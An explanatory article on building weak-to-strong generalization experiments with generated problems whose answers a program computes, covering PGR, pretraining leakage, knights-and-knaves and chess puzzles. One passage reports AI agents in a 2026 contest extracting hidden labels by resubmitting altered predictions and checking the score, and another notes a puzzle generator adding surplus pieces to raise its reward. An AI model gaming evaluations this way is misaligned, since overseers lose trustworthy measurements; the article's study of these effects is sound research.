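# Generated problems with computable answers as tests of weak-to-strong generalization

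## Why weak-to-strong experiments use problems whose answers cannot be recalled

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on the flawed labels of a less capable one and then scores higher than the model that supplied them. AI safety researchers study it as a small-scale version of a problem they expect to face later, that of supervising systems more capable than people. Developers now steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This depends on raters who can tell good output from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether that code follows the user's intentions or is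 safe to run.

The group, then at OpenAI, had no superhuman system to test, so it built an analogy in which a small language model stood in for the human overseer and a large one stood in for the superhuman system. Because the tasks had known correct answers, the researchers could measure how far the large model surpassed the small model that supervised it.

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, a long first phase of training on an enormous body of text. If that text included the test questions and their answers, the large model may score well by recalling them, and the experiment is then a poor test of supervision. Using a program to generate new problems and compute their answers prevents this, but the model can still use everything else it learned in pretraining. Much of the confusion about these experiments comes from assuming that preventing recall of the answers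 also removes the effect of that other learning.

### Three steps and a score

The experiment needs a task with correct answers, called the ground truth, and two pretrained models of different ability. It then runs as follows.

1. Make the weak supervisor. The experimenters fine-tune the small model (train it further on one narrow task) with correct answers for half of the training data. The small model then labels the other half, and gets some of it wrong.
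2. Train the strong student. The experimenters fine-tune the large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train the strong ceiling. They fine-tune another copy of the same large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do the task with perfect supervision.

All three models then take the same test, on problems that none of them trained on. The usual summary of the outcome is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

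PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

In an invented example, the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test problems correctly, the strong student 70%, and the strong ceiling 80%. The student closed 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. If the student had matched the ceiling, the PGR would be 1. If it had learned to copy its supervisor perfectly, it would have scored 60%, and the PGR would be 0. EleutherAI, a research group that has written about the method, points out that such a student gets this low mark for doing exactly what its training rewards, which is reproducing every label, including the wrong ones. A student that scores below its supervisor has a negative PGR. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5, so a PGR means little without the three scores.

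Burns and colleagues ran the three steps with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They used 22 public language datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 50%, along with chess puzzles and OpenAI's own data on which chatbot replies people prefer. Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, though the chess results were mixed. The largest students often had a PGR above 0.5 on the language datasets, but PGR was usually near 0.1 on the preference data. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

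Researchers still use this design. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used it to compare human researchers with AI agents, with a half-billion-parameter model supervising a four-billion-parameter one. Two human researchers spent seven days on four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. A high PGR for one pair of models on one dataset may not carry over to others.

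### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to their language results and called it pretraining leakage. They wrote that many of their tasks may have appeared in pretraining at least indirectly, as questions on online forums or as slight rewordings. Their example is SciQ, a dataset of simple science questions. The pretraining data of the GPT-4 models very probably contains similar text.

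The objection covers more than copies of test questions. In the pretraining text, people answer science questions, judge arguments and correct one another. A large model has therefore already seen skilled human performance, and the weak labels may only have to indicate which kind the experimenters want. Nobody has written down a demonstration of a superhuman skill, so a model that had one would have learned it some other way, for instance through reinforcement learning. The OpenAI group calls such a skill latent and suspects that it would be harder to elicit with weak labels, in which case the leakage "could cause our results to be overly optimistic". The group tested this conjecture in one small image-classification experiment without the leakage, and the student beat its supervisor there too.

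On seven of the language tasks, they also compared fine-tuning on correct labels with putting five solved examples in the prompt. On many of these tasks, the five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models. This suggests that these models already had some of the knowledge they needed and could use it after seeing a few examples, which left a supervisor little to teach them.

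One might hope that PGR corrects for recall, on the grounds that the ceiling model recalls the same answers as the student and the advantage cancels. It does not cancel. Suppose, to extend the invented case, that the test has 100 questions and the strong model memorized the answers to 40 of them in pretraining. On the other 60 it has to work, and there the scores are as before: 60% for the supervisor, 70% for the student, 80% for the ceiling. If training on weak labels leaves the memorized answers intact, the totals are:

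| | 60 new questions | 40 memorized questions | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Strong student | 42 | 40 | 82 |
| Strong ceiling | 48 | 40 | 88 |

The PGR is now 22/28, or about 0.79, although the student's ability to get past bad labels has not changed. The memorized questions raise the average because they count as perfectly recovered gap.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how many test questions four public base models could reproduce. Base models come straight out of pretraining and are the usual starting point for a strong student. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it keep writing past its answer, and counted the other questions from the same test set that it wrote out in full with the correct answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA,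 one of the 22 datasets in the OpenAI experiment. Marking those questions wrong lowered its score on the dataset from 98.6% to 14.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of OpenBookQA, and none of the four models reproduced any complete question from HellaSwag or PIQA, two more of the 22.

A zero on this probe is limited evidence that a model did not train on the benchmark, since the match had to be exact apart from capitals and spacing, and a model can train on a question without ever reciting it. The figures also provide no evidence about the GPT-4 models of 2023. But anyone who repeats the experiment today with an old benchmark and a downloaded base model has to consider that the student model may have already trained on the answers.

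### What the experimenter can withhold

Generated problems are the obvious remedy. For example, a program can pick two prime numbers (numbers divisible only by themselves and 1), multiply them, and print the product. The task is to find the two primes. One run might print 7,387, whose factors are 83 and 89. All the problems this program can produce form a problem family, and 7,387 is one instance of it.

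An experimenter could try to keep four things from the strong student:

| Withheld | In the factoring example | Does a new instance withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | The question "which two primes give 7,387?" | Yes, if the family is large enough |
| Its answer | 83 and 89 | Yes, on the same condition |
| The method of solution | Dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a division comes out even | No |
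| All knowledge of the domain | What numbers, division and primes are | No |

The size of the primes matters because products of two-digit primes are few, and lists of their factors are on the web. There are about 404 million ten-digit primes, which form roughly 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> pairs, and any training text can contain only a tiny fraction of these. An experimenter who uses primes of this length can be confident that the student has not seen the question or its answer.

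Even when a problem instance is new, a model may have learned the method for solving it during pretraining. Every arithmetic textbook explains trial division, and a model may have read thousands of worked examples. *Task Contamination* (2023) distinguishes test data contamination, where the test examples and their labels were in the pretraining data, from task contamination, where training examples of the same task were. Task contamination can matter a great deal. On classification tasks where it was impossible, the models in that study rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) offers an intuition for why. A model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can complete the next by habit, even though the next question is equally new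 to both.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found similar evidence by tracing a model's answers back to its pretraining documents. The answers to factual questions often appeared in the most influential 0.01% of documents, but the answers to simple mathematics problems, such as two-step arithmetic and linear equations, did not. In three of the four cases examined, a document that influenced the model's work on one mathematics problem also tended to influence its work on others of the same type, as one would expect if the documents had supplied a procedure. So a student can bring the whole method from pretraining even when it has no answers to recall.

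Rewording a problem protects less against recall than generating a new instance. Spiesberger (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned models on semantic duplicates of benchmark items, which have the same content in different words. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points on held-out items from the same benchmark, but the gain mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks. The same may happen with a generator that only changes the names and numbers in a familiar word problem.

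Experimenters can go further and withhold the rule itself. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) uses generated images of four geometric shapes and pairs each shape with an arbitrary token such as "alpha". No pretraining data can contain the pairing, so a model that beats the 25% expected from guessing must have learned it from the examples in the prompt. The shapes themselves are still familiar from pretraining. Experimenters can hardly withhold the whole domain from a language model, because a model with no notion of number could not interpret the factoring question.

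If a student trained on weak labels for ten-digit factoring problems recovers half the gap, recalled answers cannot explain the result. Pretraining leakage in the OpenAI group's sense still could, because the group is concerned about models having seen skilled performance during pretraining, and textbooks contain many examples of it.

### Who holds the answers

Factoring also shows why experimenters can get computed answers with little work. The problem is hard to solve but easy to check. Dividing 7,387 by each prime in turn takes 23 attempts to find a factor, and this method becomes impractical when the primes are long, but checking the answer takes only one multiplication, 83 × 89. The generator doesn't even need to check, because it selected the primes before computing their product.

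The weak supervisor must label problems without being able to check its answers. Suppose it has to factor a number and wrongly guesses 73 and 101. If it could multiply them and compare the product, 7,373, with the number, it would discard the guess and keep trying until it had a correct label. The student would then train on ground truth, just as the ceiling model does, and would have no performance gap to recover. The supervisor may have trained on correct answers to other problems, as it did in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, but it has to rely on its own ability for the problems it labels. To keep the supervisor's training problems separate from the ones it labels, Burns and colleagues put questions that shared a premise into the same half of the data.

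The student sees the problems and the supervisor's labels during training, and only the problems at test time. It must also be unable to run the checker, as must anything else that helps produce its answers. In the 2026 contest, one task was to judge whether a piece of code was correct. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of that work by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the AI agents wrote tests, ran the code and read off the right answer, which made both the weak teacher and the strong student unnecessary. The team had removed all labels from the agents' working environment and kept them on a separate server that returned only a PGR score. Agents still extracted labels by changing their prediction on a single test item, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

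The experimenter also has the ground truth and is supposed to use it only for measurement. People overseeing a superhuman system would not have it, but Burns and colleagues allow themselves access "for scientific and evaluation purposes". They acknowledge that they checked their methods against it many times during development, and for that reason they held out their largest model and about half of the language datasets. They also measured how much using the ground truth can improve results. Strong students tend to improve early in training and then get worse as they pick up the supervisor's errors, so stopping at the right moment helps. Using the ground truth to choose that moment raised the PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with using the weak labels to choose it. The group calls this cheating and does not count it as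 a valid method. The same problem arises when an experimenter trains with many random seeds and keeps the one with the best test score, because the reported score then depends partly on correct labels even though the student never saw them.

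## Generating mathematics and logic problems with computed answers

Knights-and-knaves puzzles make a good first problem family because a short program can generate them and a reader can check the result by hand. Each person in the puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Each makes a statement, and the task is to work out who is which. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) includes these puzzles in a public library of more than 100 generators, each with a program that verifies answers.

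### From a seed to a finished problem

Whatever the family, the experimenter goes through the same six steps.

1. Choose the family. Here Ada, Ben and Cleo each make one statement about the other two. A speaker can claim that one of them is a knight, that one of them is a knave, that the two are of the same kind, or that they are of different kinds. That gives every speaker six possible statements and the family 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 puzzles.
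2. Draw the parameters from a seed, a number that starts a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same draws, so anyone with the program and the seed can recreate the dataset.
3. Obtain the answer.
4. Check that no other answer fits.
5. Write the problem out in words.
6. Reject duplicates. The program should compare problems before it puts them into words, since a puzzle in which Ada and Ben have swapped names is the same puzzle. No test problem should match a training problem either.

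Suppose the seed gives this puzzle. Ada says that Ben is a knave. Ben says that Ada and Cleo are of the same kind. Cleo says that Ben is a knight. Each person is either a knight or a knave, so there are eight possible assignments, and a program can try them all.

| Ada | Ben | Cleo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | Knight | Out: Ada, a knight, would be lying about Ben |
| Knight | Knight | Knave | Out: the same |
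| Knight | Knave | Knight | Out: Ben, a knave, would be telling the truth |
| Knight | Knave | Knave | Fits all three statements |
| Knave | Knight | Knight | Out: Ben, a knight, would be lying |
| Knave | Knight | Knave | Out: Cleo, a knave, would be telling the truth |
| Knave | Knave | Knight | Out: Ada, a knave, would be telling the truth |
| Knave | Knave | Knave | Out: the same |

Only one assignment fits, so the puzzle is usable. Changing a single statement can make it unusable. If Cleo instead says that Ada and Ben are of the same kind, the fourth and sixth rows both fit, and if she says that they are of different kinds, no row fits. Of the 216 puzzles in the family, 72 have exactly one solution, 74 have none and 70 have more than one, so a generator that draws the statements at random has to discard two thirds of its puzzles on average.

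Each additional person doubles the number of assignments, so five people give 32, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. A program can check a million assignments quickly, but a model that reasons in words can't list them and has to find a chain of deductions. This particular family is easier than the number of assignments suggests, because every statement in it reduces to a rule about odd and even. Ben's statement, for example, fits exactly when the number of knights among the three is odd. Ordinary algebra can therefore solve a puzzle with twenty people in some thousands of steps. This shortcut doesn't work for statements joined by "and" or "or". Reasoning Gym has separate settings for the number of people and for the depth and width of their statements, and the experimenter may need to raise all three.

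### Three ways to obtain the answer

The method that needs the least computation is to choose the solution first and build the problem around it, which researchers call planting a solution. The factoring generator does this, and it needs no check for other answers because a number has only one prime factorization. Planting also puts no limit on difficulty, since a program can multiply two primes that are too long for any existing method to recover from their product.

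Most families have no such guarantee. Suppose the program makes Ada a knight and Ben and Cleo knaves, then gives each of them a random statement that fits. Cleo must say something false, so the program accepts "Ada and Ben are of the same kind", and the puzzle now has a second solution. A student that finds the second solution is marked wrong. The problem is worse if speakers may only call one another knights or knaves. Swapping all the knights and knaves then leaves the statements consistent, so no puzzle in the family has a unique solution. A perfect reasoner would match the stored answer at most half the time, which would make the measured strong ceiling much too low.

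A planted solution can also leave statistical traces in the problem. In satisfiability, a standard logic problem, each clause names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a particular value, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. To plant a solution, a program picks the values, draws clauses at random and discards any clause that those values violate. A clause on three given variables can have eight patterns of true and false. The planted values violate one pattern, and a given variable appears with its planted value in four of the remaining seven, or 57% of the time, compared with 50% if no clauses were discarded. For a variable that occurs in 21 clauses, choosing the value that appears more often gives the right answer about three times in four.

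A student could learn to count in this way without reasoning about the clauses. If the counting rule scores well above chance when run as a baseline, the generator needs changing.

The second way is to generate the problem freely and run an exact solver, a program guaranteed to find a solution if one exists. To check that a solution is unique, the solver forbids the one it found and searches again. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) computes the answers to arithmetic and sorting problems directly and uses solvers for problems such as Sudoku. Where a problem has several solutions, it lists all of them and accepts any. Computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which limits the experiment to problems the solver can finish, though the paper reports that typical cases take under a second.

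Solver bugs are more dangerous than slow solvers because they produce consistent errors. A ceiling model trained on the solver's answers may learn the bug and get credit for it, while a student that reasons correctly loses marks. One defence is to check the answers with a second, separately written solver. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) generates problems in defeasible reasoning, where a conclusion stands until a stronger argument defeats it. Its generator builds a set of premises, rules and conflicts, confirms that the set contains the reasoning the task is meant to test, and passes it to a program that computes which claims stand. The generator rejects candidates that fail either stage. The group then ran an independently written program on all 11,400 theory evaluations in the released problems, and its results matched the first program's on every status compared. The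 programs differ only in how they identify rules with identical content, and rescoring the models with the second program changed no overall score by more than 0.1 points.

The third way is to write a checker and accept any answer that passes it, which removes the need for a stored answer. In half of the ArgGYM tasks, the model has to change the set of arguments so that, for example, an accepted claim is defeated. The program applies the change, recomputes the result, and gives credit if the claim is now defeated and the rules remain consistent. This method suits problems with too many valid answers to list. The difficulty is anticipating useless answers that still pass, such as adding every available argument. On one pair of tasks, Deveci and colleagues reject any answer more than twice as long as the shortest one they recorded.

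A checker has another drawback in weak-to-strong experiments. When a problem has several right answers, agreement with the supervisor is a poor measure of whether the student is copying the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if a grid has four shortest routes and the supervisor labels it with one of them, a student that gives another is also right but disagrees with the label. Yes-or-no questions and problems with one answer avoid this.

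None of the three methods protects against bad wording. Reasoning Gym's shortest-path problem asks for a sequence of directions, such as "right right down", but its last sentence tells the model to find the length of the path. In the published example the stored answer is "up right right", but a model that took the last sentence literally would answer 3. A correct answer can also be marked wrong because of its format. Small models are especially prone to format errors, so it helps to count them separately. In a sample of 11,671 failed answers to ArgGYM's analysis tasks, Deveci and colleagues found only six that were correct but in the wrong layout.

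### How improbable a match is

An experimenter can compare the test problems with the student's training problems, but usually has no access to the strong model's pretraining data, so the argument that the model is not recalling answers has to rest on probability. Srivastava and colleagues reason that if a generator can produce M different problems, all equally likely, and the pretraining data contain N of them, then a newly drawn problem is among those N with probability N/M. They estimate that M is above 10<sup>15</sup> for every task and N is below 10<sup>12</sup>, so the probability is below one in a thousand.

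For the ten-digit primes of the factoring example, with their 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> pairs, the same N gives about one in 80,000.

These are probabilities for a single problem. Srivastava and colleagues test most models on 1,000 problems per task variation, so their bound allows for one match on average. One recalled answer would change the score by only 0.1 percentage points, which hardly matters. They also warn that real training data contain many duplicates and favour popular sources, which makes a fixed benchmark more likely to have leaked. This is less of a worry for a problem drawn uniformly from the whole family after pretraining, because the chance of a match depends only on how many different problems from the family the data contain.

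M is doubtful because Srivastava and colleagues count combinations of settings and random seeds, and different seeds can produce the same problem. Stojanovski and colleagues likewise write that no two instances from their generators are identical, but their factorization generator by default draws from the numbers 2 to 1,000, so it can produce only 999 distinct problems no matter how many seeds are used. If an experimenter trained a student on 2,000 draws from that range, about 86.5% of the test problems would already be in the training set.

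BeyondBench has a similar weakness in N-Queens, which asks for n queens to be placed on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. The boards range from size 4 to size 12, so there are only nine problems unless some pieces are placed in advance. Srivastava and colleagues give a figure of just over 10<sup>12</sup> for N-Queens and for satisfiability, which conflicts with their general claim of 10<sup>15</sup>. At 10<sup>12</sup>, N/M can be close to 1, so the argument guarantees nothing.

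Renaming also inflates M. With nine people, the knights-and-knaves family above gives each speaker 72 possible statements, for 72<sup>9</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>, puzzles, which is well past the threshold. But the nine names can be shuffled in 362,880 ways without changing the logic, so only about 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> puzzles are logically distinct. That is fewer than the pretraining data could contain under this argument. BeyondBench similarly counts Sudoku puzzles that differ only by swapped digits as separate instances. Spiesberger found that training on reworded questions raises scores on a benchmark, so an experimenter should count problems that differ only in these superficial ways as one.

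The argument also assumes that nobody has published the generated problems. The main BeyondBench results all use seed 42, and the software is public, so anyone can generate those problems and post them with their answers. A new experiment needs a new seed, which the experimenter keeps private until the models have finished answering.

### Public generators and their scores

Several public collections can save an experimenter the work of writing a generator. For *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) gathered 62,231 existing puzzles of 94 kinds from puzz.link, a Japanese puzzle community, rather than generating new ones, and used a solver to confirm that each has exactly one solution. The benchmark consists of 300 of these puzzles.

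| Collection | Source of the problems | How it verifies answers | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | More than 100 generators | A program for each task | o3-mini, 63.5% on the hard settings (2025) |
| BeyondBench | Generators for 44 tasks | Direct computation or exact solvers | GPT-5, 83.6% with tools and 66.8% without (2025) |
| Pencil Puzzle Bench | Puzzles written by people | Solver for uniqueness, rule checker for every move | GPT-5.2, 27.0% in one attempt and 56.0% with a board checker (2026) |
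| ArgGYM | Generators for 12 tasks | Argumentation program, checked against a second one | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 82.4% (2026) |

The scores are not comparable across rows and are a poor guide to the best current models. The Reasoning Gym figures date from 2025, and Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. The 27.0% for GPT-5.2 understates what the model could solve, because 35% of requests at that setting failed before it returned an answer.

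Waugh argues that recall is unlikely because the puzzle community considers it bad manners to post solutions. This argument is reasonable for the past, but it is weaker than one based on the size of a problem family. It is also getting weaker, because the full dataset includes step-by-step solutions that Waugh offers for training models.

A developer may have trained a downloaded model on thousands of problems from a popular public generator, in which case a new seed gives new instances of a very familiar task. Stojanovski and colleagues built Reasoning Gym for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on generated problems and a program rewards correct answers. When Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this way on fresh ArgGYM problems, its success rate on problems outside the training set rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Writing a new family of problems is safer, and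 the experimenter can also test the finished dataset for signs of recall.

### Setting the difficulty

A weak-to-strong experiment needs a supervisor that makes plenty of mistakes and a ceiling well above the supervisor's accuracy. A nearly perfect supervisor leaves the student little room to improve, and when the ceiling is only slightly higher than the supervisor's accuracy, a few lucky answers can change the PGR a lot.

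Experimenters produce both the supervisor and the ceiling by fine-tuning on correct answers, so the scores that matter are those after fine-tuning. Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned models on 66,000 BeyondBench problems and tested them on problems generated from a different seed. Their results show how one might choose the difficulty for a weak-to-strong experiment, though they were not running one. The models discussed here are Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

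| Score after training on correct answers | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 78.2% | 51.4% | 18.8% |
| 7 billion | 89.2% | 68.4% | 28.6% |
| 14 billion | 88.4% | 72.1% | 34.2% |

With the smallest model as supervisor and the largest as student, the medium problems are the best choice. The supervisor gets about half of them wrong, and the ceiling is 20.7 points above its score, compared with 10.2 points on the easy problems and 15.4 on the hard ones. With the 7-billion-parameter model as supervisor, the easy problems are useless because the supervisor slightly outscores the ceiling, and the medium problems leave a gap of only 3.7 points. Scores from before fine-tuning would overstate that gap, since they put the same two models 7.6 points apart.

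The experimenter therefore has to try several settings, fine-tune both models at each one, and compare the results. Simply increasing the size of the problems would be quicker, but size is an unreliable measure of difficulty. In the BeyondBench tests, models typically solved 80–90% of 4-by-4 Sudoku grids and fewer than 10% of 9-by-9 grids. On cryptarithms, sums in which letters stand for digits, longer words often made the problem easier, and one model's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4%. Waugh found that the number of moves in a solution explained only 9% of the variation in how often models solved a pencil puzzle. The compressibility of the list of moves explained 39%, perhaps because a model can extend a repetitive pattern once it has found the beginning.

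Some large problems are hard only because their answers are long. The Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves for n disks. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, which Srivastava and colleagues estimate at 49,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models write. A model with a lower output limit cannot finish the list. Srivastava and colleagues exclude such problems, and an experimenter should too, because otherwise a difference in output limits will look like a difference in skill.

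A "hard" label also goes out of date as models improve. Reasoning Gym's hard setting for factorization uses numbers from 1,000 to 5,000, and a model can factor any of them by testing the 19 primes below 71. The ArgGYM benchmark gives every model the same 1,440 problems, in fifteen levels of increasing structural richness. On the top five levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 23.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 49.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 76.5%. A stronger student could therefore outscore Gemini 2.5 Pro by a wide margin on these problems if that model were the supervisor, but could outscore Gemini 3.8 Flash by much less.

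The amount of reasoning a model does before answering affects its score as much as the choice of model does. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.5% on ArgGYM at low reasoning effort and 82.4% at high. GPT-5.2 scored 0.3% on the pencil puzzles with reasoning switched off and 27.0% at its maximum reasoning setting. The experimenter therefore has to measure difficulty again for each new model and reasoning setting, using problems that will not appear in the final test.

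### What a code interpreter changes

A model with a code interpreter can write and run programs while it works on an answer. It can solve a puzzle about who is lying without reasoning through the statements, by translating them into a few lines of code and looping through the possible assignments of liars and truth-tellers to find the one that fits. The problem then tests whether the model can turn words into a correct program.

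For weak-to-strong experiments, the larger effect of tool access is on the gap between models. Srivastava and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-5 on their hard problems without tools, with code execution alone, and with code execution, a calculator and web search.

| | No tools | Code execution | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
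| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.8% |

The largest model leads the smallest by 28 points without tools, but by less than two with all of them. An experimenter who used GPT-5-nano as the supervisor would therefore have almost no performance gap to study when all the tools were available, since most of the ability would come from tools that both models share. Very weak models benefit less because they have trouble using the tools. Qwen2.5-3B used them properly in 41.2% of cases, compared with 94.2% for GPT-5.

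A tool that checks answers has a different effect from one that computes them. Waugh let models make moves on the puzzle board and ask which rules they had broken. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 20.2% to 56.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved 0.3% of the full benchmark in a single attempt and 30.0% of a smaller set when it could check its moves. As with the factoring checker, neither the supervisor nor the student should have such a tool, because the models would get credit for work the tool did.

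The cleanest design gives neither model any tools. This is easy with downloaded models, which can use only the tools the experimenter connects. Commercial models are harder to control because their tools may already be on. The main BeyondBench ranking lists GPT-5 at 83.6% with tools enabled, alongside open models that had none, so attributing the whole difference in scores to reasoning ability would be a serious mistake.

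## Using chess puzzles

In a chess puzzle, the solver must find the best move in a given position. Chess puzzles were the only task in the 2023 OpenAI experiment whose answers came from a program, and their results looked quite different from those on the language datasets. They have two drawbacks compared with generated logic problems. For most positions no program can prove which move is best, and the puzzles usually come from a public file that includes the solutions.

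### Where the correct move comes from

When few pieces remain on the board, a program can work out the exact result of every move. It lists every possible arrangement of, say, two kings and a rook, and marks those in which one player is in checkmate. Then it works backwards, marking a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every legal move leads to a position that the opponent wins. It repeats this until no more positions can be marked, and the rest are draws. The resulting endgame tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, kings included. Several moves often win, so an experimenter who wants one answer per puzzle has to keep only the positions with exactly one winning move.

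A program can also prove a short forced checkmate on a fuller board. Lichess, a free chess website, gives a sample puzzle with 22 pieces in which White moves a bishop to e6 with check. The black king's only legal move is to d8, and White's queen then mates on f8. A program can confirm this by trying every reply, and it can check whether any other first move also forces mate in two. It can't easily prove that all the other moves fail to win eventually, so the question with an exact answer is "which move forces mate in two?" rather than "which move is best?"

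For everything else, experimenters rely on a chess engine, a program that plays out millions of continuations and estimates who stands better at the end of each. Lichess uses Stockfish, a free engine that plays far better than any human. To make its puzzles, Lichess went through 600 million games and had Stockfish re-examine the interesting positions, searching 40 million positions each time. According to Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!*, that search limit is 16 times the one used for the site's previous puzzle set. The work took more than 100 years of processor time. Every move of a solution has to be an "only move", meaning that any other move would leave the player considerably worse off.

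*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) counts a solution as unique if Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances is at least 0.5 higher after the best move than after the second-best move. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, chose this threshold empirically.

An answer obtained this way is strong evidence but not proof, because the engine stops searching at some point and estimates the rest. A deeper search sometimes changes the answer. Feng and colleagues look for such positions because they want puzzles with counter-intuitive solutions. The main term in their measure is the depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution, and about 2.1% of Lichess puzzles meet their standard. If the engine had stopped just short of the necessary depth on one of these, it would have produced a wrong label that was indistinguishable from a correct one. An experimenter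 can reduce this risk by repeating the search with a higher limit or a second engine and discarding every position where the answer changes.

The format of the Lichess file can also cause wrong labels. The file stores the position before the opponent's last move, so the first move listed is the opponent's and the solution begins with the second. A program that reads the first move as the answer will train models on the wrong player's moves. Lichess makes an exception to the only-move rule for mates in one, where any move that gives checkmate solves the puzzle. A scoring program that accepts only the listed move will mark some checkmates as errors.

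### Getting new positions

Lichess puzzles come from games that people played on the site, so they are not freshly generated. Anyone can download the whole set, which contained 6,057,356 puzzles with solutions in July 2026. A strong student may have trained on that file or on the original games, which Lichess also publishes.

The simplest remedy is to use only puzzles from games played after the model's pretraining data ends. This works only if the developer has disclosed when that is. Each puzzle in the file has a link to its game, so the experimenter can look up the date. The link also makes it easy to avoid splitting puzzles from the same game between the training and test sets.

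Another option is to place a few pieces at random and look up the answer in an endgame table. The positions are new in that nobody chose them, but there are relatively few, since five given pieces can be arranged in only about 915 million ways, some of them illegal. The BeyondBench argument about recall allows for up to 10<sup>12</sup> leaked instances, so it guarantees nothing for a set this small. Recall is probably less of a worry than the count suggests, because the tables are compressed binary files, which a text collection is unlikely to include. The greater drawback is that endgames test only a narrow part of chess.

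Feng and colleagues generated full-board positions with a generative model that they first trained on Lichess puzzles, written as strings of characters, and then trained further with reinforcement learning. A position earned a reward of 1 if its solution was unique and counter-intuitive, 0 if the position was legal but its solution was not both, and −2 if the position was illegal. With only this reward, the model tended to repeat a single high-scoring puzzle. They therefore added filters that rewarded only positions that differed enough from earlier ones in both piece placement and solution. They also withheld the reward from boards with surplus pieces, such as a second white queen, because the model had learned to add them to raise its score.

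The training raised the share of counter-intuitive puzzles in the model's output from 0.22% to 2.5%. At that rate, generating the 105,000 puzzles in the OpenAI experiment would take about 4.2 million attempts, and an engine would have to check each one. A weak-to-strong experiment doesn't need counter-intuitive solutions, so an experimenter could drop that requirement and presumably keep far more of the output. The novelty filters compare a new position with the model's earlier output and a sample of Lichess puzzles. To rule out recall, an experimenter should also compare it with the full Lichess file.

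In *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026) released what they describe as the first open-weights models for generating chess puzzles. A user can specify a tactical theme or part of the board, and the model fills in the rest. Training the model to predict the best move along with the position improved the uniqueness of solutions by 11.6%, and reinforcement learning increased the yield of positions with both a unique solution and the right theme by 89.1%. By choosing the themes, an experimenter could train a student model on one kind of tactic and test it on another.

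Selkee and colleagues also note that changing a single piece can invalidate a whole solution. A model that recalls the answer to a similar position may therefore get the new one wrong, which makes near-duplicates less of a problem in chess than in a knights-and-knaves family, where swapping the names leaves the logic unchanged. To also withhold some of the student's knowledge of the game, experimenters have to change the rules, as in the chess variants used to test for recall.

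### The OpenAI chess experiment

Burns and colleagues used an existing dataset of Lichess puzzles. They drew 50,000 at random to train the weak supervisors on correct answers, another 50,000 for the supervisors to label as training data for the students, and 5,000 for testing. The prompt listed the moves that led to the position, in the same notation as the chess games in the models' pretraining data, and the model had to continue with the best move. Many puzzles require a sequence of moves, but only the first one counted.

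A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so a random guess is rarely right, unlike on the yes-or-no language tasks. A student that gives the same wrong move as its supervisor has therefore probably copied it or made the same misjudgement.

The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and rose substantially as the supervisors grew. It could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, though, the PGR fell as the student got larger, whereas it rose on the language tasks.

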